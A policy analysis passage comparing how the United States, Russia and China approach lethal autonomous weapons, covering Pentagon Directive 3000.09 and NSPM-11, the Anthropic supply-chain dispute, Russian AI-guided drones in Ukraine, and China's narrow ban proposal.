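In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Officials have since disclosed less. One told a civil society briefing in January 2023 that he could not comment on individual weapons, Human Rights Watch (2023) reports. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming" about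 how it applies the directive. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

At the time of the 2019 statement, it may be that nobody had yet proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the armed services may have interpreted the exemptions broadly. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the Pentagon does not publish how it classifies each weapon.

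Congress should be able to see more. In three successive defence acts it has required the secretary of defense to:

- notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, with the reasons;
- send them a full report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons;
- notify them of any waiver.

According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, a waiver notice is due within 30 days and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The same act expanded the yearly report to cover legal reviews. The notices and the report go to the committees, so they don't directly help voters or a foreign government trying to judge whether American restraint is real.

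The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. By early December the 2023 text still seemed to be the latest public version. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which could contain unpublished rules.

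Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of risks to American troops, allies and partners in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the revision. He asked what would offset those risks if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to write the review process into law. Its June draft of the next defence act would also have required that operators can supervise and stop these weapons, that the weapons keep records of how they selected targets, and that the Pentagon log accidents and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft relied on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work, but the department's budget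 request that year would have cut that office by two-thirds.

### Why Washington says human control is not a legal duty

Although the directive requires human judgment for every weapon it covers, American diplomats refuse to call human control a legal requirement. They argue, roughly, that humanitarian law puts its duties on people, but no treaty specifies how much control people must have over a weapon while carrying them out. In their view, control is one means of meeting those duties, and how much of it helps depends on the weapon and the situation. For example, a ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles would probably do worse if they had to approve each shot.

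The United States chose its vocabulary to fit this argument, using "judgment" and avoiding "control". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every context. On this view, judgment means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't need to steer it by hand. In a second 2018 paper, the United States argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If so, a fixed legal requirement for control could rule out the weapon that would have killed fewer people.

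Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that the law already implicitly requires control, and they have a good case. A commander must weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, and she cannot do this without some idea of where, when and against what the weapon will strike, however accurate it turns out to be. The ICRC compares using a weapon without that knowledge to blind firing, which is unlawful even if the shell happens to land on a barracks, because legality depends on what the attacker knew and aimed at as well as on the result.

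A flexible standard can still be binding. The ban on "excessive" harm and the duty to take "feasible" precautions are also flexible, and both bind the United States in war. A treaty could require enough control for a commander to make the judgments the law demands, and let the amount of control vary with the weapon.

An American lawyer could object that such a rule adds nothing, since a commander who cannot make those judgments is already breaking the law. Even if so, that is a weak reason to oppose writing the rule down. A more serious worry is that a separate duty of control would let other governments condemn an American strike for giving the operator too little say, even if it harmed no civilians. The seriousness of that worry depends on how the treaty defines control, which is a reason to negotiate the definition.

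The legal status also matters because policies change. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the main American rules on autonomous weapons. A treaty obligation would have limited what it could write.

### From a declaration to a no vote

Under President Biden, the United States offered other governments a declaration that creates no legal duties instead of a treaty. The State Department published this Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. Its commitments, such as legal reviews, testing and oversight by senior officials, resemble those in the Pentagon's own directive. By November 2024 it had 58 endorsers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American vote for the UN resolution that December was consistent with this policy, since the resolution did not open treaty negotiations either.

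When the United States changed its vote in 2025, its policy on treaties hardly changed, since Biden's diplomats had also opposed a negotiating mandate. But it stopped supporting non-binding texts as well. In November 2025, it said that the separate resolution on military AI could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects this with President Trump's description of AI as a race for global dominance. It is reasonable to think the same reasoning was behind the vote on autonomous weapons that season, though the explanation was about the military AI resolution.

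Activity under the Political Declaration seems to have declined too. Writing after the February 2026 summit in Spain, Horowitz and Kahn refer to the work that the declaration's members "previously" did to help other militaries build expertise, and suggest that the summits could take over some of it.

### Fewer barriers and a new command

At home, the Pentagon was trying to adopt AI faster. On 9 January 2026 it issued three memoranda that the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a wartime-speed programme for AI, data and innovation. (The Department of War has been the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025.) Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes the strategy memo on "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI. In the memo, the Pentagon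 also foresees AI agents doing everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

That phrase could describe either an autonomous weapon or decision support. An agent that carried out most of the steps but left the decision to attack to an officer would be decision support. The instruction to remove barriers is more worrying for anyone who values the senior review, because the review's two rounds of approval by three busy officials are a deliberate bureaucratic barrier.

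On 30 September Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. In a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability and promised the president a candidate for commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate his existing powers if legislation did not pass.

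The command has less to do with autonomous weapons, in this report's sense, than its name suggests. Its mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers, and people will pilot many of them remotely. But jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot, and an army with thousands of drones does not have a pilot to spare for each one. The command will therefore probably lead to more requests for autonomous drones, which the three reviewing officials will have to handle.

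### The dispute with Anthropic

Most of these decisions happen out of sight. One became public in early 2026 because a supplier refused the Pentagon's terms and then sued.

The supplier was Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Hiebert cites press reports that American forces used it for intelligence assessments, strike planning and battlefield scenarios in Iran, all of which are forms of decision support.

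Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeal court's opinion to reconstruct what happened next. In January Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

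According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, ordering all federal agencies to stop using its products and barring defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

Anthropic's stated reason for the weapons clause was reliability. According to Hiebert, it would not license its models for fully autonomous weapons until it could be sure that the weapons would not fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. This is the objection from unpredictability, which better technology could resolve. Anthropic was not arguing that a machine should never select a human target, as Guterres and Spoljaric do.

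The Pentagon's case concerned who decides how the military uses Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change the model's weights and safeguards. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised concern that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". Thayer (2026) defended the government's position more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He argued that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

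This argument has some merit. Few people would want a missile manufacturer to decide which wars its missiles may be used in, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. That justifies finding another supplier, but courts have disagreed about whether it also justifies treating the first one as a security threat.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside a designation made under one procurement law. She found that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026) and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that the law covers anyone who can manipulate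 a product to deny its use, even if their motive is good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is aimed at deception and that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not deceiving anyone.

Both rulings stand because they concern different laws, so Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

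### What the dispute revealed

The Pentagon could refuse to let a vendor forbid the use of Claude in weapons even if it had no intention of using it that way, and neither ruling depended on a plan to build such a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) therefore claims too much when it calls the Pentagon's decision "a clear sign" that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

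The agreement that the Pentagon reached with OpenAI, on the day it blacklisted Anthropic, also suggests that the veto mattered more than the weapons. OpenAI's national security chief defended the deal by pointing out that the models would run only in the cloud. An autonomous weapon needs software on board, she argued, so nobody could build these models into one. If she is right, the Pentagon accepted as a technical arrangement something close to what it had refused as a contractual ban. (The arrangement is weaker than a ban, since a model in the cloud could still pick targets and send them over a data link.)

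Under the American interpretation, no law forbids autonomous weapons as such or requires a set amount of human control. A contract allowing "any lawful use" therefore leaves the Pentagon's own directive as the main limit on these weapons, apart from the general law of war, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive that directive. Anthropic's clause was a limit the Pentagon could not change alone. NSPM-11 has since turned the Pentagon's objection into policy. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which their missions depend, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. According to the summary of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not external regulators, accountable for AI.

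How the decision was made is also troubling. A cabinet secretary gave a chief executive three days to agree to terms that covered whether a widely used AI model could select human targets. Congress had no part in the process, and if Anthropic had signed, the public might never have heard of the clause.

At the appeal court hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI helped to justify excluding Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability was also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The judges' argument is awkward for anyone who favours both the designation and autonomous weapons, because if a model is too unpredictable to be trusted in the supply chain, it is hard to see how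 a similar model from another company could be trusted to choose targets.

### Is the United States less concerned?

The American record suggests some moral concern. The government has made its own moral argument, that more accurate weapons spare civilians, and it has written rules to make weapons work as commanders intend. Those rules give much less weight to the objection from dignity. The directive requires reviewers to consider law, reliability and risks to bystanders, but not whether a machine should select a human being at all. To that extent, the United States seems to reject an objection that Austria and the ICRC accept. Hegseth's slogan of September 2025, "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality", suggests impatience with the law as well, but the directive's requirement for legal review appears to be still in force.

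The belief that existing rules are enough fits the record better. The United States sets out its rules better than almost any other government, but it does not show publicly that its forces follow them, and the reports to Congress only partly make up for this.

Fear of rivals is certainly part of the explanation. Officials have said the United States may have to build these weapons if its competitors do, and NSPM-11 accuses those competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". This fear could explain US opposition to a treaty that China or Russia might break, but it does not explain the refusal to sign non-binding principles or the treatment of an American company.

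The Pentagon's senior review of weapons could involve moral reasoning that is kept secret. But if the 2019 statement was accurate, the review examined no weapons in its first six years, so there were no senior decisions to keep secret from that period. What has happened since then is unknown.

The events of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the administration also does not want anyone outside the chain of command to set limits on its weapons. That would explain the UN votes, the summit in Spain and the quarrel with Anthropic. The administration could have this motive whether its internal review is careful or careless. Congress is the only outsider that can impose rules on the Pentagon without its consent, so the Senate committee's draft would be a good test of this explanation. The draft would write into law much of what the Pentagon says it already does, and the Pentagon could not rewrite that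 law.

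## Russia: open rejection of new rules

Russia has opposed new rules on autonomous weapons for as long as the expert group has met. In November 2017, as the group began work, Russia announced that it would not adhere to any international ban, moratorium or regulation, Defense One (2017) reported. In June 2026, its representative at UN talks on military AI was still "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Russia has set out its reasons in a series of public papers.

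### Existing law as the answer

In 2024 Russia told the UN Secretary-General that it saw no "convincing reasons" to immediately restrict or ban autonomous weapons or change humanitarian law. It argued that existing law forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and that the official who assigns an autonomous weapon its mission is responsible for its use. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons, though Russia stresses that they need not disclose the results. These arguments are close to the American position.

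Russia weakened the argument in a working paper of June 2026. In it the Russian Federation (2026) called a "unified and clear understanding" of how existing law applies to military AI a "necessary precondition" for states to meet their obligations. Governments have no such understanding, as their dispute over human control shows. Yet Russia wants to keep out of the discussion many of the terms that others have proposed for reaching one, including "reliability, explainability and traceability", which it considers subjective and non-legal. (The same paper lists greater reliability as a way of maintaining human control.)

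The argument also assumes that states follow the law in good faith. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, a 120% rise in casualties from the year before. It also cites investigations by the UN and Human Rights Watch that describe Russian forces deliberately targeting civilians. This is good evidence against relying on Russia's good faith. But human pilots controlled many of these drones, sometimes over fibre-optic cables that could not be jammed, so the attacks are poor evidence against autonomy. They also challenge the view that human control is enough to protect civilians.

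### Weapons that supposedly do not exist

Russia called the "lack of working samples" the main problem in the 2017 discussions. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), it complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality". Russia seems to have made the same point at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe as late as 2025.

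Whether the claim is true depends on the definition. In its 2024 submission, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". A drone that blows itself up on its target is arguably ordnance, so it would fall outside the definition even if it chose the target itself. A drone whose crew had programmed its route might also fall outside it. In 2018, Russia also said that existing highly automated systems should not qualify and that drones did not belong in the discussion.

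Russia can therefore use AI-guided munitions in Ukraine and deny, without contradicting itself, that autonomous weapons exist. But the denial is not evidence of what its munitions can or can't do, because the definition would exclude them regardless of their capabilities.

Russia's position does contain a contradiction. In 2024, Russia also said it was "common knowledge" that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators and make fewer errors. Nobody can know this if no working samples exist. If the evidence comes from automated systems that armies already use, those systems are relevant and Russia has no good reason to exclude them.

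### Human control on national terms

Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat at a UN debate in May 2023, who acknowledged that human control was the priority for many delegations and added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." The quotation is unconfirmed, as Hiebert gives no reference and there seems to be no written transcript of that month's expert session, only audio such as the UN's *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2023). The remark does not appear in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, campaigner Acheson's (2023) account of the session.

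The session at which the diplomat may have spoken was tense. Observer states, international organisations and civil society groups had to leave on 19 May at Russia's insistence, according to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023). The remaining delegations' main conclusion was that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, a rule that already applied.

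Even if the quotation is genuine, it does not show that Russia opposes human control. In a 2021 paper for the expert group, Russia said it was committed to keeping such control however advanced the weapons became. But it rejects a common standard and says each state should choose its own "forms and methods".

The methods Russia lists include limits on target types, duration, area and scale of use. The ICRC wants to make much the same limits compulsory, so the two sides disagree less about what good practice is than about whether it should be required. But Russia's list also includes training operators and controlling the disposal of components. A government that may choose any item from the list can describe almost any weapon as under human control.

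In its 2024 submission, Russia did set itself one demanding standard, saying that the control system should allow a human operator or an "upper-level control system" to intervene and even deactivate the weapon. On any natural reading, a drone with no communications link would not meet that standard.

### Useful technology and inconvenient consciences

Russia also warns that limits could hold back peaceful robotics and deny developing countries access to AI. This concern supports drafting a treaty carefully, but it is a weak argument against having one. The CCW's protocol against blinding lasers, for example, has not stopped hospitals and armies from using lasers for other purposes.

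Russia also makes a stronger argument, shared by Arkin and the United States, that these weapons could spare civilians by making fewer mistakes than soldiers do. In its 2024 submission, Russia also listed the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" as a cause of harm that autonomous weapons could reduce. Some attitudes, such as hatred of the enemy's religion, do get civilians killed. But a soldier who refuses to fire on civilians is also acting on a moral attitude, and the submission does not mention that replacing the soldier with a machine would remove this safeguard too.

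Russia has become more dismissive of ethics as a subject for negotiation. In 2024 it argued that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience could not by themselves justify a ban. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), which explained Russia's vote that November, objected to an "unwarranted emphasis" on human rights and ethics. By June 2026 Russia was calling ethical considerations "counterproductive" in the UN dialogue on military AI, and it considered the protection of human dignity an inappropriate topic there. A government could hold that view and still have moral doubts about the weapons, but it is the closest Russia's written record comes to rejecting the moral objection outright.

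### How autonomous are the drones in Ukraine?

For most of the Russian drones that use AI in Ukraine, an operator chooses the target and the software only helps to hit it, so they are not autonomous weapons. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the first three weapons in the table. The last row draws on Ukrainian findings about drones that struck the city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026.

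| Weapon | Who chooses the target | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Operator | Refines the final approach |
| Molniya, standard version | Operator | Follows the chosen target if jamming cuts the link |
| V2U | Apparently the drone | Searches for targets and selects among them |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia version | Crew chooses the site; drone apparently chooses the object to hit | Recognises types of object, such as propane tanks |

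The standard Molniya shows why simple AI spreads. Volunteers designed it in garages from foam and plywood, and early versions reportedly cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. Russian forces reportedly launched around 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets in September 2025.

*Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence announced in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. CSIS considers it likely that Russia has used the V2U in combat as a fully autonomous weapon. Its most striking example is from May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and attacked. However, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted that June and July still carried mobile-network modems, so an operator might have redirected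 the seven. The evidence of autonomy is stronger for the drones recovered in October and November, which had no means of communication. Even then, what a V2U can do depends on how well its developers trained the software, and Calibre Defence cautions that the claim of autonomy probably involves "a lot of nuance".

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the *New York Times* that the crew had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks (Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.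 Three days later, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported the first confirmed shoot-down of an autonomous Molniya.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and they contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The fatal drone was in a group of about six that gave off no radio signals. The data was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code, which they said showed the kinds of object the drone would attack.

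The missing antenna rules out a pilot controlling the drone by radio, but a drone flying to preset coordinates would also lack one. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products, but this does not show what the drones used them for. The case for autonomy therefore rests mainly on the code, which only Ukraine's specialists are known to have examined. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the one that killed three people. Ukraine has an obvious interest in the story and has been testing similar weapons itself. Still, the details are consistent, and outright invention seems unlikely.

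If the account is right, the drone had real but narrow autonomy. The Harpy searches a whole area for radars, whereas this Molniya was sent to one address and chose what to hit there. Under the Pentagon's directive, an official could even argue that it was semi-autonomous, since a person had selected the petrol station. The choice of target needs the most explaining. Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed these drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres, and nobody has explained why.

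### Rules that outsiders cannot read

In 2025 Russia told the UN that in 2022 its armed forces had adopted a "Concept" on developing and using AI weapons. It gave the document's title but not its contents. The Lieber Institute describes the document as internal guidelines on human accountability, but we cannot tell from that description who must approve a weapon or what tests it must pass.

Other documents contain little more detail. Russia's ten-year armament programme is classified, according to CSIS, although President Putin said in June 2025 that it should focus on advanced technology, particularly AI. A March 2026 draft law on AI would regulate civilian developers but exempt defence and security.

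The history of the Molniya also casts doubt on Russia's claim that its national procedures handle legal reviews well. The weapon came out of private workshops, and the state paid for mass production only after soldiers had used it in combat. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov has said he is satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly". It is hard to see when lawyers would have reviewed such a weapon before its first use, and Russia has published nothing that shows whether they did.

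Russians have argued about autonomy among themselves, and FPRI's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022) covers those debates as they stood just before the full-scale invasion. The debates are harder to follow now because Russians have risked prison since March 2022 for "discrediting" the army. An officer with moral doubts about the V2U would have good reason to keep them private, so the lack of public dissent is weak evidence that nobody has such doubts.

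### Why Russia refuses

Military need is the most obvious explanation for Russia's position, although the war in Ukraine cannot have created it. SIPRI attributes much of the expert group's failure to agree on a substantive report in 2021, before the invasion, to opposition from Russia and a few others, notably India and Cuba. In the war, both armies jam drones and hunt their pilots, so a weapon that needs neither a link nor a pilot is valuable. Russian commentators had already made a version of this argument. Russtrat's *Moscow is not on the side of killer robots*, from December 2021, argues that combat robots save the lives of a country's own soldiers.

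The political scientist Anna Nadibaidze argued in 2022 that Russia's view of itself as a great power guides its position. On this account, Russia wants a world with several centres of power and recognition as an equal among those who write the rules. In 2017 the analyst Sam Bendett, quoted in TechSpot's *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots*, had similarly linked the refusal to Russia's emphasis on sovereignty. This explains well why Russia prefers the Geneva group, where it has a veto, but less well why years of equal treatment there have not made it any readier to accept binding rules.

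Distrust of Western-led rules is Russia's own explanation. In June 2026 it argued that standards for "responsible" military AI would give one group of countries "complete freedom of action" while holding back "undesirable" ones. Russia has some reason to think so, since it is already under Western export controls. (They leak badly. CSIS found that American companies had made 57% of the AI-relevant processors it identified in recovered Russian drones and other unmanned systems.)

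In 2018 Russia was ready to support a French and German plan for a political declaration on human control, according to The Moscow Times (2018). In 2025 it took "a negative view" of a declaration on human control announced at a summit in Paris. The two texts may have differed in ways that mattered to Russia, but the collapse in its relations with Europe is a likely reason for the change. Distrust can therefore explain why Russia now rejects even voluntary texts. It explains less convincingly why Russia refuses binding law, a position Russia had already announced in 2017 and the United States largely shares.

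The war may also have turned rules on autonomous weapons into a bargaining chip, as it has many other issues. If so, Russia's position should shift when it gets something unrelated in return, such as sanctions relief, even though the weapons and the arguments stay the same. Russia has not publicly offered such a trade. Evidence of one could come from records of private talks or a sudden concession during a ceasefire.

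Other governments could more easily test why Russia rejects new rules by offering to negotiate a ban on only what Russia itself calls lethal autonomous weapons. The ban would not cover Russia's exploding drones, so Russia would have little military reason to refuse. Holding the talks in Geneva, where Russia would keep its veto and help draft the treaty, would also meet most of its concerns about status and Western control. If Russia still refused, the most likely reasons would be that it expects others to widen the definition later or that it does not want to be bound at all.

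## China: support for a ban on a narrowly defined weapon

Unlike Russia and the United States, China has said on and off since 2016 that it could support a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. But the ban it describes would cover so few weapons that China could probably sign without giving anything up. It also abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

### Five characteristics

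Chinese diplomats have long argued that states must define autonomous weapons before discussing anything else about them. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, written for the CCW's 2016 review conference, calls a definition the "precondition and basis" for that discussion. In April 2018 China proposed its own definition, which lists five characteristics.

Two examples, one real and one imaginary, help show what a ban on weapons with all five characteristics would cover. The real one is the Harpy, which Israel sold to China in the 1990s. The imaginary one is a small drone that flies over a town and attacks every person its camera detects. It has no radio, so nobody can call it off, and its software does not change after launch.

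| Characteristic | Harpy | Imaginary drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality: a payload sufficient to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably, since nobody approves the strike | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started | Only if the crew cannot call it off | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets | No, it attacks radars | Yes |
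| Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No |

The Harpy lacks at least two of the characteristics. The drone has four, but the ban would apply only if its makers also let it learn new abilities on its own. Few armies would want that, because a weapon that nobody can stop or predict endangers the side that launched it.

The drone would be illegal even without the ban, since humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks. The same is true of any weapon with China's fourth characteristic, so the ban would add very little to existing law.

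In a 2023 journal article quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Qiao-Franco and Bode call the definition "somewhat narrow". Chinese delegates could reply that a working paper they submitted in 2022 presents the list of five characteristics as open-ended. Negotiators could therefore treat the five as marks of the worst weapons and also discuss weapons with only three or four of them, or they could add a sixth condition and make the ban narrower. China has not said publicly which it would prefer.

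### A ban on use only

On 13 April 2018 China's delegation in Geneva announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban should cover only use, so states could still develop and stockpile the weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, as the analyst Elsa Kania noted in CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). A position paper China had released a few days earlier did not mention support for a protocol, according to the Lawfare version of her article.

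The two announcements do not contradict each other, although the coincidence looks bad. A government that expects its rivals to cheat might sincerely want nobody to use a weapon and still want to be able to build it. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, China's preferred precedent, also bans use and transfer without banning production. The danger is that an army with a stockpile of these weapons could break a ban on use within hours of deciding to.

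China has sometimes sounded more urgent. During the 2017 talks it warned against building "the fence after the sheep are eaten", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*, a campaigners' newsletter. A ban limited to use would leave that risk in place, because states could still develop the weapons.

### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed a two-tier approach in which states would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It defined unacceptable weapons as those with all five characteristics from China's earlier definition, and suggested that states work towards a legal instrument against them.

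For China, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control and comply with humanitarian law, and people must be able to suspend it "at any time". This last condition goes beyond the Pentagon's directive, which does not require it of every autonomous weapon. A drone with no antenna, like the ones Ukraine recovered in Zaporizhzhia, could not meet it.

Such a drone would not count as unacceptable either, unless it also killed indiscriminately and taught itself new abilities. It fits neither of China's two categories, and the paper has no rule for such weapons. This is a serious gap, because armies that face jamming have good reason to want weapons without a link.

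In its paper, China says that even for acceptable weapons, countries should "decide on their own specific measures". Its strict test would therefore bind nobody, and on this point its position is close to Russia's. China also asks the experts to distinguish weapons aimed at people from weapons aimed at equipment. The ICRC's proposed ban is based on the same distinction, but China attaches no rule to it.

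In 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden put forward their own two-tier proposal. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, they wanted to outlaw lethal systems that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". This ban would have covered more than China's, because a weapon would not also have to be indiscriminate or self-teaching. It was still modest, since armies rarely want weapons outside their own chain of command.

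China is much more receptive than Russia to discussing ethics. Its 2022 paper refers to the "common security and dignity of mankind" and suggests that states make ethical norms a priority. In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW, which its ambassador Li Song called China's first proposal on regulating the field (Xinhua (2021)). It submitted another on AI ethics in November 2022, as Global Times' *China calls for strengthening AI ethical governance* (2022) reports. The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the 2021 paper "gibberish". That is too harsh, but the policy does not, in fact, prevent China from building these weapons.

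In the 2022 paper, China also makes a moral argument for military AI, saying it should reduce combatant casualties and protect civilians. China warns that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences. The Pentagon would agree with nearly all of this.

### Openness to a protocol in November 2026

By late 2025 China was saying less about a ban. China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the CCW the most appropriate forum and supports consensus and a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. It does not propose a protocol on autonomous weapons or repeat the five characteristics, and it devotes more space to China's help with clearing landmines than to autonomous weapons.

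At the review conference in November 2026, China and Iran were among the states that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol", according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. The summary doesn't quote China, so "willingness" could mean that China would have joined a consensus formed by others, or that it actively wanted negotiations. It also doesn't say what China thought a protocol should prohibit.

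If China meant a ban on weapons with all five characteristics, its position had not changed since 2022. A willingness to negotiate from the experts' draft would be a real change, because that draft covers far more weapons. China also took little risk by sounding open, because Russia was objecting from the first day and China could expect the conference to fail whatever China said. This does not show that China was insincere, but its statement would be better evidence of its intentions if Russia had not been there to block the result.

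### What Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November, while diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He described the agreement in three ways, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

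- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

(Bessent actually spoke of "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

The first version could restrict autonomous weapons, since choosing a target is a military decision. The other two would hardly restrict them. If a general ordered an invasion and released ten thousand self-targeting drones, a human would have been involved in launching a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a person who switches on a Harpy is involved even though the weapon then selects its own target.

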